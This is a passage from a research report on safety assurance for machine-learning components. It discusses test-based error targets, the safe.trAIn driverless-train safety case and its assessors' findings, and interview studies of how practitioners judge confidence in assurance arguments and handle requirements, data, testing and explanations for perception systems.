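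A warehouse robot might watch for people to signal that it may go first. The dangerous mistake is to see a signal that nobody gave. If the target is at most one such mistake in 1,000 cases, and the testers want at most a 0.01% chance of passing a robot that misses the target, they need 9,206 independent cases without a mistake, because 0.999^9206 is just under 0.0001. A robot that made one mistake in 10,000 cases, ten times better than required, would still fail this test about 60% of the time. Proving that a component meets a target can therefore require a component much better than the target, or much more testing.

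A successful test supports the claim that the error rate is below the target if the test cases represent the robot's real work and the developers have not used them before. It does not show that the target is strict enough, that the result holds in a different warehouse, or that the developers did everything reasonable to make the robot safer.

The ALARP claim addresses this last point. While they build and analyse the model, developers keep adding safety measures as long as the benefit justifies the cost. For example, they might search for better training settings until the improvements level off. They then don't have to invent a pass mark for every metric. But doing everything reasonable may not be enough. If the best available system misreads one stop sign in 200, a car that relies on it will regularly fail to give way to other drivers. An assessor can also object that nobody can tell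 when developers have done all they reasonably can, because too little is known about which safety measures work.

Separating the two claims narrows the questions the assessor has to answer and prevents the assessor from treating effort as evidence of results. But both claims depend on a good specification, and if everyone forgot to include wheelchair users in it, neither claim would reveal the omission.

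### A trial assessment of a driverless train

In the safe.trAIn project, certifiers examined a safety case for a learned component. From January 2022 to March 2025, a German consortium led by Siemens developed a prototype system to detect people and large obstacles in front of a driverless regional train. Driverless metros already run on closed tracks, but a regional train may meet a person or a fallen tree. The partners aimed to show how a safety case could work, not to complete one or get the train approved.

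EN 50716, a new European standard for railway software, appeared during the safe.trAIn project and marks machine learning "not recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Röhrig (2025) concludes in the final report of the assessor TÜV Rheinland, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, that developers may still use machine learning if they justify its use for the particular application. Because no ready-made package of measures exists, they must also show that their measures are effective enough for the required SIL. The existing railway rules still apply to the train as a whole.

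European railway rules allow three ways to set an acceptable level of risk: following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad explain that no suitable code exists and that metros are too different to serve as the comparison. The system could also be compared with a human driver, but drivers' performance is hard to measure. A simple assumption of one error per 1,000 hours leads to a strict target, whereas a recent study found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

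The consortium therefore estimated the risk. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain in Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. The safety experts analysed what could follow such an encounter and derived a limit of 1% on the probability that the system fails when needed. Meller and colleagues set this probability equal to 1 minus recall, so the detector needs a recall of at least 99%. This works only if testers measure recall over encounters rather than single images.

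Meller and colleagues also equate the 1% limit with SIL 2. Adler and Klaes's objection applies here, since the probabilities attached to integrity levels were never meant for software faults. Meeting the limit would not show that a detector's developers had worked with the rigour SIL 2 requires.

The partners built the safety case for the learned components around 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels and data that does not represent the real world. They broke each concern into goals for the particular component, derived requirements they could check, and looked for evidence. For inaccurate labels, for example, they combined automatic checks with manual inspection. Many requirements need a threshold, and Zeller and Schnitzer admit that experts have to choose it by judgement when nobody can determine how a concern affects the safety of the whole train.

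Zeller and Schnitzer list four relevant concerns that the project could not show to be under control: the gap between synthetic and real images, rare situations, uncertainty in the model's outputs, and changes in the data during operation. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) had treated the first as especially critical for the train's track detector. The project never addressed uncertainty, and it had not applied the available methods for changing data. Since the strategy was to show that every relevant concern was sufficiently mitigated, these gaps left the top claim unsupported.

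The assessors found further problems. Röhrig was not convinced by the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, or by the evidence that the tests were representative and large enough. The developers had used heatmaps to show which parts of an image influenced a detector, but what heatmaps prove depends heavily on who interprets them. It was unclear whether combining the detectors improved the performance of the whole system. Nobody had examined whether the software tools used in development were reliable. *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, by a second assessor, TÜV NORD, explains that tool reliability matters more for machine learning because the training tools produce the component's behaviour, and errors in them are harder to discover.

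Tests sometimes revealed dangerous failures that the developers could not fix, often because changing the trained system would cause side effects elsewhere. The technical safety report therefore has an extra section, numbered 2½, for such failures and other uncertainties about the system's behaviour. An assessor then has to decide whether the train is acceptable despite a known fault.

Röhrig judged the prototype's detection performance insufficient for the intended use, and TÜV NORD reports that it did not reach the required range of 600 metres. Both assessors thought the general approach promising if developers carried it out more thoroughly. Meller and colleagues describe the assessment more mildly, saying that it found the approach plausible and easy to follow, with reservations because the system was a prototype. The accounts agree about the method, but an approver would need the evidence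 that Röhrig found missing.

A later German project, AutomatedTrain, has a narrower task. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, it aims to show that trains can shunt and travel to and from their parking tracks without a driver. Global Railway Review reports that the project has also done preparatory work for future approval.

Röhrig and TÜV NORD both found that assessing a learned component involves less checking against rules and more expert judgement about the particular system. Röhrig adds that the result depends heavily on the assessors' expertise. With ordinary software, much of that judgement is already built into the standard. For the train, the assessors had to decide for themselves whether a threshold was strict enough or a set of tests large enough, and another team might reasonably have decided differently.

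## How do practitioners judge confidence today?

People who assess assurance cases in other industries also rely largely on their own judgement, and researchers have only recently asked them which methods they use. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners about this and published the results as a preprint in November 2024 and in a journal in 2025. Diemert's doctoral thesis, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026), describes the same interviews more fully. Diemert knows of no earlier study of how practitioners use confidence assessment methods.

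### Nineteen interviews

Diemert and colleagues emailed 29 people in their professional networks. Of the 25 who replied, 21 qualified, mainly by having contributed to at least one real assurance case, and 19 gave an interview. The interviewees had an average of 16 years of experience in assurance. Thirteen were in North America, four in the United Kingdom and two elsewhere in Europe. Nine had worked in the car industry (including autonomous vehicles), seven in aviation, six in defence and six in rail, and many had worked in several industries. Sixteen had reviewed assurance cases and 14 had written them, but only five had approved them.

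One interviewer asked every participant the same prepared questions by video call and followed up on interesting answers. Two analysts independently read each transcript and labelled every passage with up to three codes, such as "more work" for a complaint about effort. They then met to compare labels, and counted a code for a participant only if they both agreed on it for at least one passage.

According to Diemert, the analysts agreed on 58% of the detailed codes before they met and 97% afterwards. The first figure is a better guide to how clearly people had expressed themselves, because the analysts had heard each other's reasons before they reached 97%. Agreement of 58% is modest, but far above the 1.7% that random labelling would produce. Ten of the 19 participants later answered five more questions by email.

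Participants mostly named methods and problems without prompting, so most of the counts below are best read as minimums. If nine people mentioned checklists, for example, the other ten may also use them but not have thought to mention them.

### Review, doubts and checklists

Diemert and colleagues defined "method" broadly enough to include an informal reading by a colleague. To protect participants' privacy, they usually reported only "two or fewer" when one or two people had mentioned something.

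| Method for assessing confidence | Participants who had used it (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Peer review or similar | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Interrogation of each step in the argument | 5 |
| Attention to the personnel involved | 5 |
| Confidence arguments | 3 |
| Ratios of counts | 3 |
| Bayesian belief networks, Dempster–Shafer theory, Assurance 2.0, coarse ratings of belief, performance indicators | 2 or fewer each |

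A confidence argument is a second argument that explains why the main one deserves belief. Bayesian belief networks and Dempster–Shafer theory are two ways to calculate confidence. Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, combines logic, defeaters and probabilities.

The review category, which includes all 19 participants, covers very different activities. Five participants described what the analysts called interrogation, in which a reviewer checks at each step of the argument whether the smaller claims justify the larger one. They usually contrasted this with editorial review, such as looking for typing errors. In the pedestrian detector's argument, an editorial reviewer might reword a claim, whereas a reviewer doing interrogation might notice that no claim covers the brakes.

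One participant said that their organisation put "probably more store than I'm comfortable with" in review. Diemert also suspects that practitioners rely on review too heavily, and thinks they would benefit from better guidance on how to review well.

Many of the checklists came from standards such as UL 4600, and others from the participants' own organisations. A checklist can alert a reviewer to a missing topic only if its writers thought of that topic. The reviewer must still do the harder work of judging whether the evidence for each item is adequate, because the team that forgot about wheelchair users would have ticked a box for representative test images.

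Defeaters are meant to counter this kind of complacency by making people look for reasons to doubt the case. One participant recalled that when their organisation first tried this, it found about 25 problems that nobody there had seen before. This is the most striking result for any method in the interviews, but it is one person's recollection, and it does not show how serious the problems were or whether a second ordinary review would have found them too.

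The participants who had used defeaters generally found them valuable, but described three difficulties. The first is knowing when to stop, because there is always another possible doubt. The second is deciding what to do with a defeater once someone has answered it. Leaving it in the argument shows that the authors considered the problem, but readers who don't know the method may take it as an admission of weakness. The third is deciding whether to write a concern as a defeater at all, since the same concern can be written as a defeater ("The test set has too few human figures") or as a claim ("The test set has enough human figures").

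Diemert observes that practitioners have adopted defeaters faster than confidence arguments, even though researchers proposed confidence arguments at least as long ago. One suggested explanation is that defeaters fit into existing practices without much disruption. Another is that they let authors record doubts that the official process has no place for.

In the follow-up emails, six of the ten respondents said they had combined an assurance case with engineering models, which describe a system's design in a formal or graphical language. Four of the six thought this had increased their confidence. But the answers also showed that some of the doubt shifts to the model, because people then need grounds for believing it. Two or fewer of the ten had used formal methods, such as theorem provers, to check an assurance argument.

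### Thirteen people who distrust the numbers

The interviewer asked everyone directly about quantitative methods, so these answers are more complete than the rest. Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of these methods, one had a positive opinion, and two had no opinion. The analysts could not classify the other three. Only two participants had used a quantitative method on a real system, and both had used qualitative methods as well.

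None of the 13 critics was among these two users. Eleven of the critics knew about quantitative methods but had never applied them to a real system, one had not been aware of them, and the analysts could not tell how much the last one knew. Of the two users, one was positive and the other's view was unclear. Two users are too few to tell whether trying the methods improves people's opinion of them or whether only people who already like them try them.

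The critics gave Diemert and colleagues four main reasons, including doubt that the methods produce trustworthy results. One said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Engineers and managers trust numbers in many other parts of their work, so someone unfamiliar with the field might accept a confidence figure without looking at the argument behind it.

Participants also worried about losing information. An approver given only a figure of 0.9 for the pedestrian detector would not know whether the remaining doubt was about mislabelled images, the brakes or people in wheelchairs, and each of these calls for a different response.

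The third reason was that the result is hard to explain to an assessor or regulator. One participant imagined having to defend 86% confidence that a system would not harm anyone. A regulator could easily mistake this for a 14% chance of harm.

Finally, participants found it hard to choose the inputs. Somebody has to turn each test report or analysis into a number, and can easily get it wrong if they don't understand what the number means.

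The one favourable participant thought a Bayesian method makes it easier for experts to give an assessment. Diemert takes this to mean that experts give more useful judgements when they react to a rough figure than when they have to produce one themselves.

Independent tests of the methods, not their popularity, would show whether the numbers deserve this distrust. But the distrust has already affected how researchers present their results. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which covers the most advanced AI models, cites the 19 interviews when it acknowledges significant doubt among practitioners about absolute confidence figures. It still applies Assurance 2.0 because comparisons between cases could be useful even if no single figure is reliable.

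### What stops people from assessing confidence?

The most common barrier, which 13 participants mentioned, was the extra work, which they found hard to justify against schedules and budgets. Both careful review and calculation add work. One participant called interrogating every step of an argument labour-intensive, but quantitative methods can be particularly demanding. Diemert notes that some need two to four inputs for each element of the argument, and that a real case can have around 500 elements, so somebody would have to choose and defend between 1,000 and 2,000 numbers.

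Twelve participants complained of inadequate guidance. Some could not follow the mathematics, and one wanted to know which method to use when. Another pointed out that engineering courses don't usually cover assurance cases. One partly blamed the standards, which call for an assurance case without explaining how to assess confidence in it.

Ten participants were concerned about interpreting the results. Without knowing how much confidence a decision requires, nobody can tell whether a confidence of, for example, 0.82 is enough to put the system into service, or whether raising it to 0.87 is worth another month of work. Nine raised the related problem of subjectivity, which affects qualitative methods too. One asked whom to believe when two people put totally different numbers into the same calculation.

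Nine participants raised a problem that Diemert and colleagues call "confidence in confidence": a method meant to justify belief in a safety argument needs justification itself. People who use a calculation have to show that its formula and inputs make sense, and people who use defeaters have to show that they looked hard enough for doubts before they stopped.

Eight participants thought quantitative methods were immature. Seven mentioned problems with safety culture, such as colleagues who see the safety case as a hindrance. An honest assessment may find problems that somebody has to pay to fix, and more accurate methods would not make those findings more welcome. Six pointed out that many organisations have yet to adopt assurance cases, and three mentioned terminology. Two or fewer raised each of the other five barriers, which included poor tools and the fact that nobody required an assessment.

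### What the results are used for

Fourteen participants had used assessment results to communicate with stakeholders. Eight had used them to understand risk and eight to deal with problems in the case. Seven had used them to evaluate the argument, six to evaluate the evidence, and five to avoid confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports one's own view. Only six had used them to support a deployment decision.

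That last figure is surprisingly low, because deciding whether to rely on the system is the main reason to assess confidence. But only five participants had ever been approvers, so the figure may largely reflect the participants' jobs. Communication can also influence the decision. An author might show managers the results of a review as a sign of the case's maturity, and could fairly describe this as communication, but the managers might then release the product partly because of those results.

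Despite the barriers, 17 participants told Diemert and colleagues that assessing confidence had a positive effect on real projects. Three also remembered projects where the effect was negative. Eight thought that an assessment should be mandatory, eight that it should be recommended and one that it should be optional. Many of the other nine said they would have favoured a stronger requirement if there were minimum criteria or widely recognised methods other than review.

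When participants praised the effect of confidence assessment on their projects, they must mostly have been thinking of review, defeaters and checklists, since all of them had used review and hardly any had used a quantitative method. Their praise therefore does not support confidence assessment methods in general.

Diemert and colleagues recommend that researchers connect new methods to what practitioners already do and use them to help practitioners communicate with the system's stakeholders. They also recommend that researchers work out in detail how to apply each method, write guidance that people can follow, and confirm that the methods are trustworthy.

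Confirming trustworthiness may be the hardest of these. Diemert asks for data from both real projects and artificial settings, but explains that real data is scarce because assurance cases almost always contain trade secrets or disclose remaining risks. Companies therefore rarely publish them, and researchers have very few complete examples on which to test a method.

### Sixteen years of similar complaints

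Several of these findings date back to at least 2008. In *Automotive Safety Case* (2008), Törner and Öhman studied three Swedish carmakers before the first edition of ISO 26262 required safety cases for car electronics. They identified 18 reasons to introduce safety cases and 21 possible uses, with communication among the main ones. They also raised questions about the skills and extra work required. Diemert, who compares the two studies, notes that the ten engineers Törner and Öhman interviewed were already worried about the workload.

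For *Evidence management for compliance of critical systems with safety standards* (2015), Nair, De La Vara and colleagues surveyed 52 practitioners and found that industry had hardly adopted techniques on which researchers had spent significant effort. According to Diemert, the survey's respondents also had trouble evaluating how well evidence supports a claim. The gap between published methods and daily practice is therefore at least ten years old, and the 2024 interviews found a similar gap for quantitative methods.

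*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with nine people, out of 45 invited. Two were assessors at an American certifying agency. Seven said the clear structure of a safety case helps developers and assessors communicate. When participants later rated the importance of the benefits from 1 to 5, communication and helping people think about safety tied for the highest rating, at 3.86.

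Those nine participants also rated seven kinds of difficulty, all of which averaged above 3. Finding one's way around a very large case was rated the hardest. Uncertainty, trust and confidence, rated together, came fifth. Sixth was the worry that the approach is too flexible, because manufacturers write their own arguments and may leave out whatever doesn't suit them. Seven participants suggested strengthening the analysis by involving more people, including outside reviewers, much as people in the later interviews responded to doubt with more review.

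Stålhane and Myklebust (2023), in *The many faces of safety cases*, held group interviews with 35 risk experts at 17 companies, mostly in Norway and Sweden. Thirteen companies said that a safety case improves communication. Thirteen wanted to start writing it as early as possible, though only three developed it continuously alongside the product. Five complained that writing a good one takes a lot of time.

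These interviews also show how much confidence depends on compliance. All ten companies that explained why they write safety cases said they do it to show that they have followed the relevant standards and regulations. Six said that this is also how they build confidence in the product's safety. One company claimed that a safety case proves nothing and only describes how the developers worked. In the 2024 interviews, 12 of the 19 participants gave compliance as a reason for preparing an assurance case. Compliance offers much less support for a learned component such as the driverless train's detectors, whose developers had no ready-made set of measures to follow.

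Practitioners now use structured notations such as GSN more often to write their arguments. Diemert reports that these notations were rare in the survey of 52 practitioners, most of whom preferred ordinary text. By 2024, 17 of the 19 participants had used a structured notation, 15 of them GSN, though 13 had also used narrative text. Diemert also summarises a 2022 survey by Almendra and colleagues, which found that 52% of 31 practitioners and researchers used GSN. The direction of the change seems clear, but these figures do not measure its speed because the studies recruited different people in different ways.

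Three of the 17 companies that Stålhane and Myklebust interviewed had started to require a probability for every claim and argument, stating how strongly people believe it. They could then combine the probabilities using Dempster–Shafer theory. Two of Diemert and colleagues' 19 participants also used quantitative assessment. These findings suggest that the practice exists in industry but is uncommon.

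### Do experts reach the same judgement?

Nine of the 19 participants in the 2024 interviews worried about subjectivity, and earlier research supports their concern. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) reports from earlier interviews that safety experts varied substantially in how they assessed evidence and often based important assessments on subjective judgement.

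Experienced experts often began with an overall opinion on whether the evidence was complete and appropriate. They explained the basis for this opinion only when the interviewers questioned them further. It might be the process and techniques behind the evidence, the people involved or some feature of the evidence itself. In ordinary practice nobody asks these questions, so the expert's reasons remain unstated.

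Suppose two assessors read the test report on the pedestrian detector. One accepts it because independent engineers ran the tests, and the other rejects it because the test images contain only three human figures. If they record only their verdicts, a third person will see that they disagree but not that they considered different aspects of the report. If the second assessor misses this problem and also accepts the report, their agreement will look more reassuring than it should.

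Nair and colleagues compared the factors from their expert interviews with 16 checklists from the aerospace, avionics, railway and defence industries. The checklists added only three factors, two of them about the format and structure of documents. The experts as a group had therefore considered nearly everything on the checklists, but any one expert may have considered only some of these factors, because they were pooled from all the interviews.

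Differences can also arise before an assessor sees the case. Stålhane and Myklebust explain that companies analyse safety in different ways, identify different sets of dangerous events and therefore write different safety cases, which can lead to different conclusions about whether a system is acceptable. Authors can also split a claim into smaller ones in several ways, and the choice seems subjective. None of the experts they interviewed had a solution to this.

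These findings are strong evidence that experts approach the work differently, but weaker evidence about how often they reach different verdicts, because two assessors can use different methods and reach the same correct conclusion. To measure disagreement, researchers would need to have several assessors judge the same case independently, then compare their verdicts.

### Who was asked, and about what

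The 2024 interviews are the largest set Diemert found in research on assurance cases, but nobody has a list of all practitioners from which to draw a random sample. Diemert accepts that the results cannot support statistical conclusions about the whole profession. Even in a random sample of 19, finding 13 critics would be compatible with anything from slightly under half of all practitioners being critics to about 85%.

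Recruiting through professional networks probably skewed some counts more than others. Diemert had already co-written a paper on eliminative argumentation, a way of building assurance cases around defeaters, and five of the 19 participants had used its notation. People who know a researcher in this area are more likely than most to have used defeaters, so the share among all practitioners could be well below 12 in 19. The finding that all participants use review is less likely to be skewed by recruitment, because it agrees with older evidence that expert judgement is the most common way to assess safety evidence.

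Diemert argues that more interviews would have added little, because 90% of the codes had appeared by the 11th of the 19 interviews and all by the 18th. But the share was bound to reach 100%, because the total includes only codes from these interviews. New codes were still appearing as late as the 18th. The slowdown after the 11th is better evidence, though it only shows that people like these participants had few new things to say in answer to these questions.

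The participants also described their own work, and nobody compared their descriptions with the assurance cases they had written or reviewed. People may remember a review that found a serious flaw more readily than one that found nothing. Seventeen participants said that assessing confidence helped their projects, which is evidence that they value it, but does not establish how many dangerous flaws their reviews missed or whether their final confidence was justified.

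Diemert and colleagues did not ask specifically about learned components, which is their study's main limitation for this report. Some of the nine participants from the car industry may have worked on such components in autonomous vehicles, but the study does not count their answers separately. Nine of the ten people who replied to the follow-up emails had prepared cases for whole systems, and two or fewer had prepared one for a single component. The older studies do not provide this information either. Stålhane and Myklebust left AI out of their discussion because none of the 17 companies in their study developed AI systems.

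## What do people who work on learned components report?

No published interview study appears to have asked people directly how they judge confidence in an assurance argument for a learned component. Baweja, Jefferson and Fallon came close in *Developing Confidence in Machine Learning Results*, when they asked data scientists at a national laboratory how they gain confidence that their results are accurate, but accurate results are only one piece of evidence in a safety argument. The available evidence is therefore indirect and comes mostly from four sets of interviews about requirements, standards and explanations, in which people described problems that would weaken such an argument.

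Two of the four studies date from 2026. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) examines how requirements change for perception systems, the parts of a car that interpret sensor data. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, examines how developers apply ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles.

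The other two sets predate that specification, which came out in December 2024. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, in *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, asked developers about requirements, quality and working methods. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, asked experts whether explanations of a model's behaviour can help certify it. In the table, kappa measures how much two analysts agreed beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement.

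| Study | Interviews | Participants | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeeda and Abraham | 16, March to June 2025 | 13 practitioners and three researchers | Two people coded independently (kappa 0.8) |
| Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld | 12, then six with new people | Averages of 21 and 14 years' experience | Two people compared codes on some transcripts (kappa about 0.64) |
| Habibullah and colleagues | Seven group interviews, December 2021 to April 2022 | 19 people at five companies | At least three people coded each transcript |
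| Fresz and colleagues | 15, January to March 2024 | Experts on certification and explainability in Germany, Austria and Switzerland | Two people coded, with workshops to settle ambiguities |

The three car studies are not fully independent, because all of them come from researchers in Gothenburg who recruited largely in the Swedish car industry. Two companies, Zenseact and Kognic, employed some of Habibullah's co-authors and also some of the people Saeeda and Abraham interviewed. Where the 2026 findings match the older ones, they show that a problem has persisted in this industry, but not that it exists everywhere. In the group interviews, people heard each other's answers, so if 12 of the 19 participants discussed a topic, they did not necessarily form their opinions independently.

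### Requirements

In the older interviews about cars, the most common difficulty was breaking down requirements, which 17 of the 19 participants discussed. One participant told Habibullah and colleagues that developers can work out from a system's function roughly how accurate its perception must be, but not how precisely people must draw the boxes on the training images. Developers have to work that out from their knowledge of the software, and with so many translations, the participant said, "it is easy for things to get lost".

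In the pedestrian detector's safety argument, that loss would occur between the claims. An assessor might accept that the detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians and that the labels are correct to within five pixels. Even if both claims were true and well supported, the step connecting them could be a guess, because nobody could say whether five-pixel labels are accurate enough to meet the 7% limit.

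The targets can also be doubtful. One participant wondered whether recognising 99% of the objects was enough, and how to trade missed objects against false alarms. Another described clients who send precise, well-written requirements along with data that makes them impossible to meet.

Some participants avoid the problem by starting with a rough goal, such as driving a particular route, then building something, testing it in many scenarios and learning from the results how they want the car to behave. This is a sensible way to discover missing requirements. But if the developers wrote a requirement after seeing how the system behaved in certain scenarios, those scenarios give the safety argument only weak evidence that the system meets it.

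Others set targets by adding redundancy. One participant described running several algorithms and sensors in parallel, so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. Each can then have a reasonable target. Bloomfield and Rushby's objection applies directly, since nobody can feasibly show that the failures are independent.

The 2025 interviews suggest that requirements are still hard to specify. One researcher told Saeeda and Abraham that a good perception system has to track objects in three dimensions and predict where they will be. Saeeda and Abraham infer that developers do not always write down the timing and accuracy expected of such abilities, so the documents gradually stop matching what the system does. They call this semantic drift. The inference is plausible, but the researcher was describing what perception systems need and did not mention a document that had gone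 out of date.

### Data and labels

By 2023, Heyn and others had looked at data more closely in a separate set of interviews. They studied how developers specify training data and runtime monitors, which check a component while it operates. According to Habibullah and colleagues' summary, developers lacked guidelines for selecting data, often had no clear design domain to select it for, and got little help from safety standards.

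Six of the ten people interviewed for that work described missing requirements on data variety, or missing criteria for deciding when a dataset is complete. One team had a requirement to collect data in varying weather, but did not know what the requirement meant. Another person asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.

Reviewers need such criteria to judge the claim that a detector's images represent its operational design domain. Without them, a reviewer can confirm that the dataset contains some images of rain, but not that it contains enough. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree indefinitely without either making a mistake.

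Labels are a separate source of doubt. A participant in the group interviews described the confusion when annotators, who label the images, must say which lane a car is in while it changes lanes. Another picks out scenes such as rainy nights for checking because they suspect that annotators label people less accurately in them. Habibullah and colleagues did not measure error rates. If the suspicion is right, the labels are least accurate in the conditions where a detector most needs testing, and a test against those labels would not reveal the problem.

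One participant said that when a model performs badly in part of its domain, such as snow or darkness, the team can select more samples from that part. But some kinds of data, such as frames that contain animals, are hard to find. A team can only correct a weakness this way if it already has enough examples to notice it.

The 2026 studies neither confirm nor contradict these findings about data. Saeeda and Abraham write that coverage and labelling requirements that change cause problems later in development, but they mainly cite earlier literature for this. The people they quote talk much more about technology, regulation and performance than about selecting or labelling images.

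### Test evidence

Testers of ordinary software usually compare what a program does with a specific expected result. According to Habibullah and colleagues, testers of perception systems instead run large catalogues of scenarios and analyse the results statistically, with measures for safety, performance and comfort. One participant complained that ISO 26262 does not allow for this because it requires a product to always be correct, which the participant thought unrealistic even for classical electronics.

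One of the experts told Fresz and colleagues that two assumptions that make ordinary testing efficient also fail for learned components. The uniformity hypothesis is that one test case can represent a class of similar cases. If a program accepts speeds from 0 to 70 km/h, a tester can try a few speeds in that range and reasonably trust the program on the rest. The competent programmer hypothesis is that a skilled person wrote the software, so its errors will not look completely random. AlexNet, which mistook a slightly altered picture of a school bus for an ostrich, satisfies neither assumption. Testers can't easily tell which pictures belong to the same class, and no programmer wrote the rule that produced the error.

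The expert thought a good first step would be to document such assumptions, which people often fail to do even for classical software. A reviewer would then at least have something specific to challenge.

Much of the testing takes place in simulation, partly because some scenarios are too dangerous to try with a driver on a road. One participant in the car interviews said that companies such as Waymo and Uber ran 99.95% of their test cases virtually. That figure comes from an outsider, but it suggests how heavily a safety argument might depend on simulated results.

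Several participants doubted that simulated results support a safety argument. One asked how anyone can show that a simulated measurement will hold in the real world. Another believed that artificial camera and lidar data was not yet realistic enough for validation, and that proving it was would take more real data than testing without artificial data. This objection is strongest for rare and dangerous events. To check a simulation of a child running out from behind a bus, a team needs recordings of real children doing so, but teams simulate the event because they lack such recordings. Another participant recommended comparing simulated and real results wherever both exist. This can expose a bad simulator, but agreement on ordinary driving does not show that the simulator gets rare events right.

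When evidence comes from another company, doubts about it may have nothing to do with machine learning. One participant in the car interviews said that suppliers of satellite positioning talk readily about accuracy but had never produced a study showing that their product reached a required integrity level, so choosing a supplier took "a leap of faith". One of the ten people in the related interviews said that a component was a black box because its supplier would not reveal the details. Better methods for explaining networks would not have helped, because the obstacle was commercial.

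Monitors do not remove the need for evidence about the component either. Five of the ten had trouble defining the measures and limits a monitor should use, and one asked which score would ensure that a classification was correct. No model score can ensure this by itself. Another objected that relying on a monitor moves responsibility for safety away from the model, when safety should come from the combination of the two. The person who asked about scores also observed that passing the model's detections through a second check reduces the share of real objects the system reports, so a monitor that reduces some errors can increase others.

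An industry researcher told Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, for their 2026 thesis, that car makers sell too many variants to test them all and "have to take risks". If a manufacturer mounts the same camera at a different height on another model, the detector receives different images. Someone then has to argue that the first model's test results also apply to the second.

### The dispute over explanations

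Explainable AI (XAI) methods show why a model gave a particular output or how it works in general. Many of them rate how much each part of the input mattered, for example with a heatmap over an image. Others look for concepts that people recognise, such as stripes, or find the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output.

All 15 experts considered transparency or explainability important for developing AI safely, which is unsurprising since Fresz and colleagues had chosen them for their work on related topics. Experts had successfully used explanations to find errors, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible and understand their data better. Almost all agreed that explainability cannot truly be measured, or that measuring it would at least require user studies.

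The practitioners disagreed about how much explanations would matter for certification. One group expected them to make little difference. Some in this group thought certification would rely on other rules, such as thresholds for a model's performance. Others thought explanation methods are not robust or complete enough for complex applications, where the explanations become too intricate to be useful.

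The other group, especially those who had used the methods successfully, wanted explanations to be part of certification. They argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, and that a method that finds defects early serves this purpose even if nobody can quantify it. They saw explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, with human inspectors still involved. Fresz and colleagues do not report how many experts were in each group.

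The dispute is about whether a method must provide assurance about the model to count as evidence, or whether finding some of its faults is enough. Nobody claimed that explanations alone could justify certification. A heatmap might show that the pedestrian detector responds to the pavement instead of the person, which is an important fault that the developers can then fix. But if 500 heatmaps all look sensible, an assessor has learned much less, because nobody knows how often a heatmap looks sensible when the model is wrong. Explanations are therefore clearly useful in development, but the sceptics are right that sensible-looking explanations add little to the safety argument.

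Two of the experts raised a more general problem with certification. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard's requirements, and they assume that the evidence is correct. But an explanation can be wrong even when everyone involved is honest. Two methods can explain the same decision differently, and some methods give different results when rerun. Fresz and colleagues conclude that either manufacturers would have to guarantee that their explanations are correct, which is hardly possible at present, or certifiers would have to examine how the explanations were produced, which requires expertise in the methods.

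An expert with a background in neuroscience raised the most radical doubt. People who act on intuition can give reasons afterwards, but those reasons may not be what moved them. The expert thought explanations of a network are similar after-the-fact justifications, and that the only true explanation is the complete calculation from input to output, which is too long for anybody to understand. Fresz and colleagues reply that an ideal method might summarise the calculation correctly, for instance in terms of concepts. That would answer the objection in principle, but an assessor would still need a way to check the summary.

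The experts reported that most development processes still do not include such methods, partly because customers see too little value in them to pay for them. When developers do choose a method, they often pick one that is easy to use. SHAP, which rates the importance of each input, is common for this reason, even though the experts knew of serious criticisms of it. One participant in the earlier car interviews said the team was trying to get the whole system working first and would look into why it worked later.

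No one has since put the same question to certifiers in an interview study, but Röhrig's doubts about the heatmaps in the driverless train project support the sceptics. In the thesis, participants treated opaque models as unavoidable, and an AI researcher asked what level of performance society would accept. One of Fresz and colleagues' experts similarly suspected that certifiers might have to ask whether AI is expected to reduce injuries overall. Both questions are about how much risk to accept, and an assessor would still have to decide whether the evidence for the expected reduction is believable.

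A related problem arises when developers use AI to write the safety documents. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld's second round of interviews was about AI tools for this work, not learned components in the car. A system safety specialist said that a tool will produce what looks like a complete hazard analysis, and every sentence will read well, but the technical content can be badly wrong. A certifier who checks only that the required analysis exists and has the right form would accept it.

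### Arguments that fall behind the system

A safety argument describes the system at one moment, but developers frequently retrain and update learned components. Saeeda and Abraham's interviewees described many sources of change. One said that new software can make the same hardware behave differently. An engineering manager said that Euro NCAP, the European programme of car safety tests, used to be the only one that mattered, but each country has now begun to adjust the tests. A software engineer said that risk analyses produce different scores as tools and methods change.

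Saeeda and Abraham derive several kinds of "requirements debt" from such accounts. A validation backlog builds up when developers change software faster than testers can recheck it. Assurance lag means that hazard analyses and evidence describe an earlier version of the system. These labels are the researchers' own. They report that participants described deferred validation and documentation gaps, but most of the remarks they quote are about change itself, and they did not count overdue tests or outdated documents. The interviews are therefore better evidence that safety arguments can easily become outdated than of how outdated they are.

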